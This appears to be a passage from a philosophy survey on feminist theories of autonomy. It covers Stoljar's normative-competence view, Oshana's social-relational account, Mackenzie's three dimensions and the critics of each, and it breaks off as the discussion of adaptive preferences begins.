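Natalie Stoljar openly accepts that a theory of autonomy must judge some norms to be false. In "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000), she argues that procedural theories, which avoid such judgements, wrongly count some women as autonomous. Her argument relies on what she calls the feminist intuition. Lee (2022) quotes it in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* as the idea that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous."

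The intuition is about local autonomy. Taken literally, it covers too much, since a norm of femininity also influences a woman who shaves her head to defy it. Stoljar means women who have internalised a norm, so that they believe it and make choices in light of it.

### Luker's study of contraceptive risk

Stoljar's main example comes from Kristin Luker's book *Taking Chances* (1975). Luker wanted to find out why women who knew how to use contraception and could freely obtain it had unwanted pregnancies and then abortions. She concluded that they had acted rationally, weighing the benefits and drawbacks of contraception and deciding to risk pregnancy.

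The norms that came up in her interviews help explain this calculation. Some discouraged contraception: sex before marriage is wrong, a woman should not have an active sex life, and it is unseemly for her to plan for sex. A woman who gets a prescription for the pill has planned for it. Other norms made pregnancy attractive: bearing a child adds to a woman's worth, a woman who cannot have children is not worth marrying, and it is normal to prove one's fertility to a man or his family when bargaining for marriage.

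Stoljar accepts Luker's defence of her subjects' rationality but argues that a rational choice can still fail to be autonomous. Unlike the deferential wife, these women do not want anything servile, since a couple hoping for a baby also want sex without contraception. If something is wrong, it lies in the women's reasons. Charles (2006), in *The Limits of ‘Autonomy’ for Feminist Theory*, finds the same focus on reasons in Benson's early theory of normative competence, which allows that a woman can wear make-up autonomously, but not if she does so because she believes that her worth depends on attracting men.

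Stoljar considers five procedural conditions and argues that Luker's subjects would satisfy them all. Carol, an invented example of such a subject, is twenty-three and is seeing a man she hopes to marry. She has stopped taking the pill because she believes that decent women do not plan for sex and that a pregnancy would prove her worth as a wife.

Under a counterfactual condition such as Christman's early test, Carol's autonomy depends on whether she would have resisted learning these norms if she had noticed it happening. She probably would not have, because, as Benson argued against Christman, she would have judged the lessons by the standards they were teaching her. She has self-knowledge, since she knows that she might get pregnant and why she is willing to risk it. No inhibiting factor such as drink or terror affects her thinking. She endorses her decision on reflection, and it coheres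 with her beliefs about decency and her wish to marry.

People can coherently take a risk and regret the result, as gamblers do. Luker's subjects could therefore meet the coherence condition, which may seem the hardest for them, even though they went on to have abortions and so apparently did not want what they were risking. Carol, for example, might have been delighted to be pregnant if the man had then proposed.

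### From the study to the theory

Stoljar's argument can be set out in seven steps.

1. A preference that comes from an internalised oppressive norm of femininity is not autonomous.
2. Some of Luker's subjects took contraceptive risks because they had internalised such norms.
3. So their preference for taking the risk was not autonomous.
4. They met all five procedural conditions.
5. So meeting those conditions is not enough for autonomy.
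6. The best explanation of what these women lacked is that they accepted something false and, having internalised it, could not see that it was false.
7. So autonomy requires normative competence, which for Stoljar takes true beliefs as well as the ability to reflect critically on one's decisions.

The first five steps are valid, although a proceduralist could propose a further condition, such as Westlund's test of answerability (first published in 2003). But Carol might be quite ready to defend her view of decency to a critic, and so pass this test.

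The argument depends mainly on its sixth step. Stoljar says of women who believe that motherhood makes them worthier that they "do not have the capacity to perceive it as false." This leaves it unclear whether the theory restricts what an autonomous woman may believe or only requires her to have a certain ability. In her later chapter in Veltman and Piper's volume, Stoljar concedes that her 2000 paper conflated these two ideas, as Benson had pointed out. She adds that it is less clear whether women with such desires would fail a test of ability. The difference matters for a woman who believes what Carol believes but would give it up after an evening's argument. A direct restriction on content counts her as non-autonomous until she changes her mind, whereas a test of ability does not.

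### What is wrong with the norm?

Stoljar describes the norms as false and oppressive, and she thinks internalising them damages a woman's judgement. Any of these three features might explain why Carol is not autonomous.

The falsity of an oppressive norm cannot by itself explain why a person cannot hold it autonomously. Suppose a man learned as a boy that a gentleman never eats in the street, and still thinks less of himself when he does. The norm is silly, and he has never questioned it, though he could. He is clearly still governing himself when he waits until he gets home to eat.

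Charles argues instead that the beliefs prompt the feminist intuition because they subordinate women to men. This explains why Carol's beliefs trouble feminists and the gentleman's do not. But a norm can subordinate women without stopping a particular woman from governing herself. Carol's belief would be just as bad for women even if she had reached it after years of reading and rejecting feminist criticism. Charles recognised that her diagnosis requires a value judgement about social relations, made from outside the woman's own point of view. She concluded in 2006 that theories like Stoljar's are more concerned with human flourishing than with autonomy, and that only procedural theories should count as theories of autonomy. But by 2010 she was defending a strongly substantive theory of autonomy.

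The damage to Carol's judgement is the most promising explanation, because someone who cannot question a norm has less control over the choices that depend on it. But inability alone would also count against the autonomy of a woman who cannot give up an early lesson in equality, so the theory must require both that the norm is false and that the person cannot question it, as Wolf's does. Oppression then matters mainly as a common cause of that inability. This seems to be the best version of Stoljar's theory, but it does not fully support the feminist intuition, since some women act on oppressive norms that they are able to question.

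Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, takes Stoljar's theory to imply that the deferential wife is not autonomous, because she acts on false norms that tie a woman's worth to pleasing men. But the wife in Hill's example speaks of a woman's proper role, not her worth, so Stoljar would have to show that her belief about that role is also false and that she cannot see that it is.

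Susan Babbitt, whose argument Stoljar describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that the deferential wife would still choose deference even if she reasoned well, had complete information and vividly imagined where each choice would lead, because being inferior to men is part of her identity. She would need a conversion in her sense of self before she could choose the autonomous life that is in her objective interests. This seriously challenges the view that education alone could free her. But if her servility is that deep, the conversion gives her a different outlook, and her new judgement does not show that her old values were never her own.

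Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, discusses tests of rationality that ask what a sane and fully informed person would want. She argues that these tests let through deformed desires, or desires for one's own oppression, and adds the Kantian condition that such desires are irrational for an agent who appreciates her equal worth. Superson can therefore exclude the contented slave more easily than Stoljar can. He had decent alternatives and chose slavery knowingly, and if no social norm taught him to want it, the feminist intuition does not apply to him. Superson can still say that he would not want to be owned if he appreciated his equal worth. If he insists that he does appreciate it, she needs a thick idea of what appreciating it involves to show that he is mistaken.

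### Does the theory turn self-rule into right-rule?

Benson's main objection to strongly substantive theories is that they confuse self-rule with right-rule. A theory that denies autonomy to anyone with false values by definition rules out autonomous mistakes about values. On such a theory, a feminist who argues with Carol cannot regard her as a self-governing adult with a false belief about her own worth.

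John Christman gives a more exact version in Veltman and Piper's volume. He is willing to require certain values if people cannot reflect competently or accept themselves without them. But he faults Babbitt and Stoljar for assuming that certain values are objectively valid and inferring that anyone who fails to grasp them lacks competence. As an explanation of Carol's case, this would be circular, because her lack of competence is supposed to explain her false belief, but that belief is the only evidence that she lacks competence.

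One reply is that Stoljar excludes only a few false norms, so the thoughtful bigot, the spendthrift and the man who will not eat in the street can all be autonomous. This makes the theory less extreme, but a defender must then explain why the excluded norms are special. Superson's comparison with slavery suggests an answer. A person who misjudges her own standing is mistaken about who is entitled to run her life, which bears more directly on self-government than a mistake about money does. This answer would be convincing if Carol thought she had no right to decide, but she thinks she has that right and uses it to pursue a marriage that she believes will make her worthier.

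A better reply appeals to Carol's ability to assess her belief, since a competent woman can hold the same belief. To avoid Christman's complaint, Stoljar needs some sign of incompetence other than the belief itself. Suppose Carol greatly admires a childless aunt, and when a friend asks whether the aunt is worth less than other women, she says of course not. Yet she goes on applying the norm to herself and every other woman, and she cannot see any conflict however often the friend points it out. That would be evidence of a blind spot, and it would not rest only on her having reached the wrong conclusion. The right-rule objection therefore defeats a direct ban on certain beliefs, but not a well-supported judgement that a woman has lost the ability to assess one.

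### Telling who has internalised a norm

Stoljar would need this kind of evidence about Luker's actual subjects, and Elizabeth Sperry doubts that she has it. In *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013), Sperry distinguishes six ways a woman's choice can relate to deformed desires, with different results for her autonomy. She argues that Stoljar and Superson cannot tell these cases apart because they rely on generalisations about oppressed women and do not examine how particular women decide.

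Luker's interviews show the difficulty. Stoljar takes one woman to have risked pregnancy because she believed that fertility would make her a "real woman", but the woman may instead have acted on the knowledge that the men she might marry believed this. Women in the 1960s had strong economic and social reasons to marry, so she had to take men's values into account whether or not she shared them. Lee reports that another of Luker's subjects stopped using contraception because being responsible for it kept her from enjoying sex. Sperry interprets this as a protest against deformed desires, and adds that some subjects simply sound like people who enjoy risk.

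Lee replies on Stoljar's behalf that the theory can still apply to women who really have internalised their oppression, and Sperry seems to accept that some of Luker's subjects had. The second step of Stoljar's argument needs only a few such women. Sperry's objection is much more damaging to anyone who wants to use the theory to judge women from a distance. She concludes that the need to examine women's actual reasoning favours procedural or weakly substantive theories, but this does not quite follow, because an observer could examine a woman's reasoning closely to find out whether a false norm influenced it and whether she could recognise that norm as false.

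A related objection is that women often follow oppressive norms strategically. Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, describes a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents have chosen. No decent jobs are open to girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. She may dream of a career and of a world where finishing school would be worth it, but refusing to marry would not bring that world about. Khader acknowledges that most substantive theorists object to internalising a norm and not just to acting on it, but she thinks it is hard to tell the two apart, especially across differences of culture and power. Outsiders also tend to assume that a woman who follows tradition has not thought about it.

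Stoljar responds to this challenge in her 2014 chapter, arguing that a woman's decision may not be autonomous even if she has calculated rationally and endorses the result, because autonomy may also require an adequate range of significant options. She is right that rationality does not settle the matter, since a mugger's victim is rational to hand over her purse. But this reply changes the complaint, because the girl who marries for security lacks good options and nothing need be wrong with her values. If she lacks autonomy, it is not because she has internalised a norm, so the feminist intuition does not explain her case.

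### Does it disrespect the women it describes?

Many defenders of neutrality think Stoljar's verdict is insulting. Marilyn Friedman argues that if a neutral and a substantive theory are otherwise about equally convincing, we should prefer the neutral one, because a more demanding theory leads people to respect fewer other people. Christman says that denying the autonomy of a devout and competent woman who accepts a subservient position amounts to silencing her. Narayan objects to the view that oppressed women are capable only of "zombielike acquiescence to patriarchal norms".

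Daventry grants that it is disrespectful to deny that a woman is autonomous when she is, but argues that a critic who appeals to this disrespect has already assumed that Stoljar's theory is false and so cannot use it to prove that. The critic needs to identify women whom it would be disrespectful to call non-autonomous even before settling what autonomy is. Daventry considers oppressed women who have real skills of self-guidance and believe that they run their own lives, and asks why denying their autonomy would disrespect them.

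The most common answer to Stoljar's argument is that it would license other people to interfere in the lives of those who hold oppressive norms. Daventry replies that having the authority to govern oneself may require less than governing oneself successfully. A minimal, neutral standard could protect Carol from interference, while a substantive theory could explain how far she guides her own choices. Many theorists on both sides already hold that basic respect depends on the capacity for autonomy, not its exercise.

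Other replies concern what the verdict implies about the women. Narayan and Friedman fear that it ignores how intelligently the women handle bad options. But any theory that treats autonomy as a matter of degree allows a person to have some of the relevant skills and lack others. Diana Meyers worries that substantive theories put the burden of fighting injustice on vulnerable women who want to count as autonomous. Daventry agrees that people have duties to protect their own autonomy, but holds that those who cause or benefit from oppression have at least as strong a duty to end it. Daventry also cites Carol Hay's view that unfair obligations are still obligations, and that burdening women with them is another thing wrong with patriarchy.

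Daventry argues that when Stoljar says Luker's subjects did not choose autonomously, she is criticising the society that brought them up, not blaming any individual. Pretending that they have all the self-guidance they could want would be patronising. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar cites Daventry's paper and her own 2024 work for the view that saying someone lacks autonomy does not in itself imply disrespect.

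Daventry is right that disrespect is not evidence that a theory is false. The practical worry remains, because doctors and officials do not usually distinguish between two ideas of autonomy. Khader points out that people generally defer to someone's judgement because they think it is her own, so a doctor who hears that a patient's preference is not autonomous may well take this as a reason to overrule her. The verdict could still be true, but this risk is a good reason to be careful about how one publishes it.

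### Lee's macho man

Lee also worries that Stoljar's theory denies autonomy to too many oppressors. The example is Meyers's "unregenerate macho male", who expects to overpower his wife, may beat her to remind her of her place, and respects himself for it. He has accepted a false norm as thoroughly as Carol has, and his upbringing has left him equally unable to see that it is false. On Stoljar's theory, neither has normative competence, so neither is autonomous.

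Lee finds this implausible because the two people have such different positions in society. A woman who uses contraception may get a reputation for sleeping around and spoil her chances of marriage. If the man stops hitting his wife, the worst he is likely to face is other men thinking him soft. He can also restrict her choices with little fear of the consequences. Lee concludes that he is more autonomous than a woman like Carol and that we should hold him more liable for what he does. The comparison requires no guesses about anyone's psychology, which Lee counts as an advantage over Stoljar's approach. Lee argues that the verdict on this pair holds even though someone may be an oppressor in one respect and oppressed in another.

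Stoljar could accept nearly all of this. She can say that autonomy requires normative competence without claiming that it requires nothing else. The man and Carol would then share one defect, but Carol would also be disadvantaged by living among people who punish her for choosing differently. If autonomy comes in degrees, the man is more autonomous than Carol.

Lee's argument is less persuasive as a claim about whether people's values are their own. Suppose a slave owner and a slave both grew up believing that some people are born to serve. The owner has far more power and could give up the doctrine with much less hardship, but that does not make the belief more truly his. His liability does not obviously depend on his autonomy either. Lee considers holding the macho man liable whether or not he is autonomous, and objects that this would neglect his social role. But one could take his role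 into account when deciding what he owes his wife and still think he never really examined the beliefs he acts on.

### Autonomy or injustice?

If Lee is right that readers hesitate to call the macho man non-autonomous, the feminist intuition itself is open to doubt. Like Carol, he holds a false norm and cannot question it. The obvious difference is that her norm harms her, while his harms someone else. Perhaps readers who call Carol non-autonomous are really noticing that society has wronged her.

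Khader compares two more ordinary cases: a girl who has absorbed the belief that wives should not earn money, and a boy who has absorbed the belief that he should earn money because he is a boy. Both have been socialised, as everyone is, and Khader thinks it strange to say that autonomy is what distinguishes them. Feminists can condemn what the girl has learned as unjust. If they feel that they must also call it a loss of autonomy, she suggests, their moral vocabulary may have narrowed to something like that of libertarianism.

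The doubt is reasonable, but it does not refute the intuition. Not everyone shares Lee's reaction to the macho man, and Meyers herself says that he did not adopt his role autonomously. The intuition also seems to depend on what is going on in a woman's mind. A second woman might take the same risk as Carol only because she knows what men want in a wife. Both women live under the same unjust norms, but we are much less tempted to say that the second woman's values are not her own.

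Friedman reports a competing feminist intuition that traditionally subordinate women's lives often "nonslavishly embody and express values worth caring about". The two intuitions conflict only if Stoljar's applies to every case. Stoljar's is most plausible for a woman who cannot question what she has learned about her own worth, because she seems to have lost some control over her choices and also suffered an injustice. It is much weaker for a woman who has questioned the norm and still accepts it. Society may have treated her just as unfairly, but that unfairness is enough to explain why her case is troubling.

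## Oshana's account: autonomy as actual control over one's life

Marina Oshana argues that a society can deprive a woman of autonomy just by leaving the main decisions about her life to someone else, even if it doesn't affect her values. In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Oshana calls her account social-relational, because it makes a person's autonomy depend largely on her relations with other people. On this account, an autonomous person has "de facto power and authority" over the choices that shape her life. A person who lacks these is not autonomous, even if she approves of her situation.

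Most theorists agree that other people affect a person's autonomy. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two ways a theory can account for this. On a causal view, such as Christman's, schooling and good relationships help a person develop the skills of self-government, but whether she governs herself depends only on her own mind. On a constitutive view, such as Oshana's, her social position is part of what her autonomy consists in. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, describes an example from Oshana's book in which two women come to endorse the life of a submissive housewife through the same psychological processes, but one lives in a society that gives her no way out. Oshana can count the other as more autonomous. Unlike Mele's psychological twins, Ann and Beth, who had different pasts, these women may differ only in their present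 surroundings.

As Baumann sets them out, Oshana's psychological conditions are:

1. The person can understand and evaluate herself, and she can reason critically as well as about means to her ends.
2. Nothing inhibits her reflection.
3. She acknowledges the central features of her identity, whether or not she likes them.
4. She regards herself as worthy of directing her life.

The social conditions are:

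1. She has regulative control, meaning that she can manage the main parts of her life against people or institutions that might try to control her.
2. She has an adequate range of options, including at least one that does not involve giving up her autonomy.
3. She has the material and psychological resources to be independent.
4. She can pursue values that differ from those of people with authority over her, without risking reprisals serious enough to deter her.
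5. Nobody requires her to take responsibility for other people's needs, expectations or failings, unless her particular role makes that reasonable.

Being satisfied with one's options does not make them adequate. Joseph Raz, whose view of options Oshana shares, imagined a woman on a desert island hounded by a wild animal. He held that she could not be autonomous because she had so few options, even though no other person was oppressing her.

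### The slave, the monk and the prisoner

Oshana describes a slave who feels no alienation from his position, much like the contented slave. He could pass Christman's test, but he lacks regulative control because he cannot stop his owner from directing him against his wishes. This would be true even if the owner were indulgent and never gave an unwelcome order, because the slave could do nothing about such an order if it came. Oshana can therefore deny that he is autonomous without finding any fault in his reasoning, self-respect or upbringing. This is an advantage over theories on which he would lack autonomy only if he had some hidden damage of that kind.

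According to Catriona Mackenzie's chapter in Veltman and Piper's volume, Oshana takes a similar view of people in restrictive religious orders. A monk whom the authorities could force back to the monastery would indeed be in a position like the slave's. But if he could leave tomorrow, he seems to keep the final say over his life even while his abbot decides how he spends each day. To deny that he is autonomous, Oshana would have to hold that handing over daily control is enough to end his autonomy, however easily he could take it back. Her argument is stronger for a monk who entered at eighteen and owns nothing, since he may be free to leave but lack the resources to live anywhere else.

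Oshana's "Taliban Woman" has reflected on her life and embraces subservience out of religious conviction, but she has almost no power. She is not allowed to support herself financially. Her children's father has legal custody of them, and his male relatives would take over if he died. She has no say in her daughters' schooling, and she needs both permission and a male companion to travel. She must wear a burqa in public, and she knows that the authorities will punish any show of independence. Oshana allows that her original decision to embrace this role might have been autonomous in the local sense. But her life as a whole is not autonomous, because she can go on living as she wishes only while other people allow it.

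Oshana also considers a newly released prisoner who can reason perfectly well and wants to go back to prison. He is autonomous despite this wish, because nobody now controls his life. Taliban Woman is the reverse case, since she lacks autonomy but wants the life she has.

Oshana also denies that Hill's deferential wife governs herself, but her reason is that personal relationships and social institutions make the wife subservient, whether or not she wants to be. This explains what is wrong in many actual marriages. But in Garnett's version of the case, the husband's authority lasts only as long as his wife grants it. Like the prisoner, she has control if that means being able to take a decision back, and she lacks it if it means actually making the decisions, but only because she prefers not to make them.

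Herr's *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* summarises a 2003 article in which Oshana adds that an autonomous person must not be disposed to put obstacles in her own way. This condition would exclude Garnett's wife and, it seems, the prisoner, who would return to prison if he could. But it locates the fault in the wife's mind rather than in her position, where Oshana's theory had attractively placed it.

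### In what sense is the account neutral?

No desire disqualifies a person from being autonomous under Oshana's social conditions. A woman may admire obedience above everything else and still be autonomous, provided that nobody has the power to make her obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes Oshana's view from strongly substantive theories and calls it content-neutral in a sense.

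Oshana's account rules out autonomy under certain social arrangements. Slaves and serfs lack autonomy whatever they think of their position, because other people control their daily lives. Someone who most wants to live under another person's irrevocable authority can therefore be autonomous only until that wish is fulfilled. Martin classes the account as strongly substantive because Martin's definition of that term covers limits on a woman's relationships as well as on her preferences.

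Most of Oshana's social conditions are thin, in that people with opposed values can agree on whether they are met. A feminist and a defender of wifely obedience can both find out whether a wife may keep her wages, who would get the children and what would happen if she said no. They would find it harder to agree on whether she has to take more responsibility for her husband's needs than is reasonable for her role, because they disagree about what a wife's role is. Oshana can't just drop the reference to reasonable roles, because then every parent of a small child would fail the condition.

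Another limitation is that Oshana judges a person's life as a whole, so her verdict may not show whether a particular value is the person's own. Suppose the contented slave's owner frees him, and he stays in the same town and still admires obedience. He may now meet Oshana's conditions, but neither his admiration nor the way he came by it has changed. If the admiration is his own now, it presumably was before he was freed. If somebody conditioned him to feel it, being freed does not make it his own.

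Baumann illustrates the point with Hanna and Peter, who both feel driven to compete with anyone who challenges them. Hanna is comfortable with this trait, but everyone around her considers competition indispensable and she has no realistic way to leave. Peter feels alienated from the same trait but is free to live differently. Christman would say that the trait is Hanna's own but not Peter's. Oshana could count Peter as autonomous but not Hanna, since she requires only that Peter acknowledge his competitiveness as part of who he is. These verdicts can both be correct, because Christman is judging whether a trait is a person's own, while Oshana is judging whether the person has control over their life.

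### Christman's charge of egalitarianism

In a 2004 article, Christman argued that an earlier version of Oshana's theory had an egalitarian ideal built into it, because under it no other political arrangement would be compatible with personal autonomy. As Khader reports the argument, the theorist first decides what an autonomous life looks like and then makes the opportunities needed for that life part of autonomy itself. People who choose the wrong kind of life then count as not autonomous.

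Christman called this move "dangerous" for political reasons. He uses the idea of autonomy to identify who has a claim to justice and what their basic interests are. If a woman who accepts a subordinate place is not autonomous, a state that adopts Oshana's theory might discount what she says, whether she defends that place or complains about it.

The charge is somewhat exaggerated if it means that everyone must have equal power. A junior clerk has much less power than a banker but may meet every condition on the list. Khader, however, interprets Oshana as requiring equal opportunities. The conditions more clearly rule out being at another person's mercy. Ruling this out still reflects an ideal of how people should live together, and Oshana accepts that her account is perfectionist in a sense. She also argues that our commitment to autonomy is defeasible, meaning other considerations can override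 it. She can therefore deny that a monk's life is autonomous without concluding that he should leave the monastery.

Oshana's defenders can also question Christman's neutrality. His examples of people who cannot reflect properly include a woman with no education whom others punish whenever she is curious about different ways of life. Baumann cites John Santiago's argument that conditions like these in effect require something like a good social position. Christman can reply that the punishment matters only if it has damaged her ability to reflect, so a woman who endured it and still thought clearly would pass his test. Oshana would say that she lacks autonomy as long as others can keep punishing her.

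Mackenzie notes that Christman, in *The Politics of Persons*, treats access to basic rights and liberties as a demand of democratic justice because they enable people to be autonomous. So he and Oshana could both condemn the regime that punishes her and support the same reforms, while disagreeing about whether its victims had lost their autonomy.

### Khader on resistance and paternalism

Khader doubts that intuitions can settle such disputes, because feminists do not share them. Some regard a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana treats such a person as a central example of diminished autonomy. Diana Meyers likewise describes "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who flourish when they defy social norms. Classing these people with those who have given up seems to miss what is admirable about them. Oshana could answer that a resister may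 have great strength of mind but too little control over her life, and may be fighting for that reason. This describes the resister well, but it separates strength of mind from control over one's life, while Oshana's theory has only the word "autonomy".

Khader asks instead what feminists need the concept of autonomy for. They use it to describe a kind of character worth developing and to limit paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good. She argues that any theory that makes decent social conditions part of autonomy serves both purposes badly.

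Following such a theory as an ideal of character can be harmful. Khader's example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. People think she is more competent if she straightens her hair, keeps a certain figure and wears expensive clothes, and they are less likely to stereotype her as hostile if she seldom asserts herself directly. Meeting these expectations helps her career but may reinforce them. Khader thinks oppressed people often have to choose between their own well-being and opposing the subordination of their group. To follow an ideal like Oshana's, Lydia would have to act as if she already had equal standing, and her career would suffer. A theorist might instead define autonomy by the routes to success that Lydia's society offers, but then she would have to straighten her hair to meet the ideal.

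This is a good objection to treating Oshana's theory as advice. But her social conditions describe a situation, just as defining health is not telling a sick person to behave as if she were well. Khader anticipates this reply and says that such a theory cannot guide anyone's conduct. Khader is right, but this limits the theory's use and does not show that Lydia has real control over her working life.

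Khader's argument about paternalism is more serious. People usually object to coercing a competent adult because it violates her autonomy. If oppressed people have less autonomy by definition, this objection protects them less than it protects the people who dominate them. Coercion might even increase their autonomy by giving them more options. Khader cites Clare Chambers's argument that a ban on breast implants may be the best way to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts.

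Khader also objects that theorists who treat opportunities and self-government as parts of one good may overlook the losses a reform can cause. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy her beauty routines, and a reform replaces them with options she doesn't want. These theorists could count the change as a gain in her autonomy and fail to notice that she has lost something she cares about.

Oshana lends some support to this worry when she writes that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed to preserve the autonomy" of a competent person whose own conduct threatens it. Still, her theory does not make such intervention easy to justify. If a woman lacks autonomy because her husband controls her, an official who overrules her for her own good is also controlling her.

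Oshana also replies that oppressed people lose control because of their social conditions, not because of how philosophers define autonomy. She sometimes adds that negative freedom, or freedom from interference, can protect them from coercion. Khader answers that philosophers have some choice about which concepts to adopt and should consider the effects of using them. She also points out that liberals usually value non-interference because it protects autonomy. The danger of a second master is a good reason not to overrule a woman's individual decisions. It is a weaker reason against a ban like the one Chambers proposes, which could leave women with more options overall while taking away something that some of them want.

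### Herr on the portrayal of Islamist women

Herr objects that the debate about Taliban Woman concerns someone who hardly existed. Herr cites Elaheh Rostami-Povey's finding that the overwhelming majority of Afghan women resisted the Taliban, openly or subtly. The minority who genuinely shared its ideology were not helpless, since they gained status by enforcing its rules and "ruthlessly" suppressed other women. Herr fears that treating Oshana's character as typical encourages Westerners to see religious women in poorer countries as either dupes or prisoners of Islamic patriarchy.

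Herr's complaint is fair because Oshana named her character after an actual regime, which invites readers to apply her verdict to actual women. But an unrealistic case can still test a theory, and the contented slave is no more realistic than Taliban Woman.

Herr prefers to discuss the women's mosque movement in Egypt, which the anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied. Women from many social backgrounds began holding religious lessons at home and later in mosques, where Egyptian women had never held public meetings. In one Cairo mosque, students aged fifteen to twenty-two argued with their teacher about how far unrelated men and women may mix. Women may teach only other women, and only men may lead prayers or deliver sermons. The participants try to develop modesty, fear of God and patience in hardship until these come without effort or thought. They aim to submit to God, which often also means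 accepting male authority.

Herr concludes that Oshana would have to call these women non-autonomous, because they impose conformist expectations on themselves. Herr reaches the same conclusion about Westlund's test, although Westlund used it to defend a fundamentalist woman who is willing to answer her critics. Herr's conclusion about Oshana relies on the condition in Oshana's 2003 article about putting obstacles in one's own way. Oshana's social conditions raise different questions, such as whether a participant could leave the movement, earn her own living or refuse her husband. The answers will vary from woman to woman, and Herr says that the movement has widened women's opportunities. Oshana may therefore be able to count many of them as autonomous.

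Herr also argues that autonomy is an ideal of the modern liberal West and cannot serve as the universal standard of full human agency. For Herr, the core of agency is moral capacity, the ability to tell right from wrong and higher from lower, which the participants exercise constantly. Mahmood compares them to a virtuoso pianist, who submits to a teacher and to years of painful discipline in order to play with mastery. Herr's argument is a good reason not to treat a woman who lacks autonomy as a lesser agent, but it does not make the question of who controls her life a merely Western concern. A devout woman who wants to go to the mosque has good reason to object if her relatives can lock her in the house.

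### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Mackenzie sympathises with Oshana's intuition that people cannot lead self-governing lives while others control them. But she considers the theory too strong, because people under crushing oppression can clearly have plans and commitments of their own. She attributes the problem to the assumption that autonomy is one thing with a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions. In her chapter in Veltman and Piper, she distinguishes three dimensions, each of which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree:

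- **Self-determination** is having the freedom and opportunity to make and carry out important choices about what to value, who to be and what to do.
- **Self-governance** is having the skills to make choices that fit one's practical identity. Mackenzie favours Christman's non-alienation as the test of whether a value is one's own.
- **Self-authorisation** is regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. It involves being willing to answer for oneself, having appropriate self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem, and having others recognise one's standing.

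On this scheme, the contented slave lacks self-determination but may have self-governance. The released prisoner has self-determination, but he might lack self-governance if understanding how prison had produced his wish to go back would alienate him from it. Oshana and Christman could thus both be right about the slave, and to that extent they were using "autonomy" to mean different things.

Mackenzie also makes claims about how the dimensions affect one another. People with few opportunities may never form wishes that they could not satisfy, and people whom others refuse to recognise may lose their self-respect. She also argues that different purposes call for different standards. Doctors deciding whether to accept a patient's refusal should consider mainly self-governance and self-authorisation. For democratic citizenship, a state might have to provide extensive freedoms and opportunities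 while setting quite a low threshold for self-governance. A low threshold would do much to protect the political voice of the women Christman worries about. If society's failure to recognise a woman has impaired her self-governance, Mackenzie thinks this justifies reforming institutions and supporting her, but not interfering with her choices.

Khader replies that these distinctions do not tell us what to do when the dimensions conflict, as they would if a reform gave Lydia more opportunities but made it harder for her to live by her own values. If self-governance should take priority, Mackenzie has to explain why, and the obvious explanation is that self-governance was always the core of autonomy. Khader adds that we already have the word "opportunity" for the rest. Mackenzie considers a similar suggestion, that we replace talk of autonomy with talk of the three dimensions, and answers that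 the concept of autonomy plays an important part in many social practices. That is a reason to keep the word, but it does not help us weigh Lydia's losses against her gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the question of whether any of the dimensions is necessary or sufficient for autonomy.

Mackenzie's scheme does little to settle the argument about Garnett's deferential wife. Nobody restricts this wife's freedom, and she is not alienated from her values, so only a lack of self-authorisation could make her non-autonomous. Mackenzie says that appropriate self-respect means regarding oneself as the moral equal of others. Like Wilson's similar condition, this excludes a proud wife only if we add a judgement about how much weight an equal should give to her own plans.

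## Nussbaum and Khader: judging the life instead of the chooser's autonomy

A critic can accept that the deferential wife governs herself by values that are entirely her own and still think that living by them is bad for her. Such a critic is a perfectionist, someone who holds that some ways of living are objectively better for people than others and that this may guide ethics or policy. Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader both argue this way, mainly about women in poor countries who seem content with very little. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when poor or oppressive options have shaped it, though they disagree about what more the term requires.

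Adaptive preferences matter in practice because economists often measure people's welfare by how far they get what they want. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) cites 1944 figures from India, collected after the Great Bengal Famine, that Amartya Sen used. Only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers. A planner who relied on these reports would send the doctors to the men, although malnutrition was more common among the widows.

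### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), which takes its title from a fable. A starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares that they are too green. Elster uses the fox against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks this only because he can't have them, so his opinion hardly justifies keeping them from him.

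Elster objects to how the fox's preference changed. Wanting something out of reach is painful, and an unconscious process relieves the pain by removing the want, as Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. If the fox had deliberately taught himself to prefer fruit that grows lower down, Elster would call this character planning and regard it as autonomous. His test is therefore procedural and content-neutral, since the verdict doesn't depend on whether grapes are good for foxes.

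Elster's test doesn't rule out the preferences of people who never wanted anything better. The fox wanted the grapes before he talked himself out of them, but a girl whose family has always fed her brothers first may never have wanted an equal share. Her wants pass the test because she has no frustrated want for an unconscious process to remove, although they follow her opportunities even more closely than the fox's do. Sen had people like her in mind when he described someone who has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies".

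Sensible adjustments also fail the test. Nussbaum mentions childhood dreams of becoming the best opera singer or basketball player in the world. Such dreams usually fade without any decision to give them up, which is often good. Elster could answer that the fox deceives himself about the grapes, whereas the adult doesn't conclude that opera is worthless. That would exempt most people who outgrow a dream, but also many victims of deprivation, since a hungry woman can be satisfied with little without believing anything false about food.

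### Vasanti and the limits of better information

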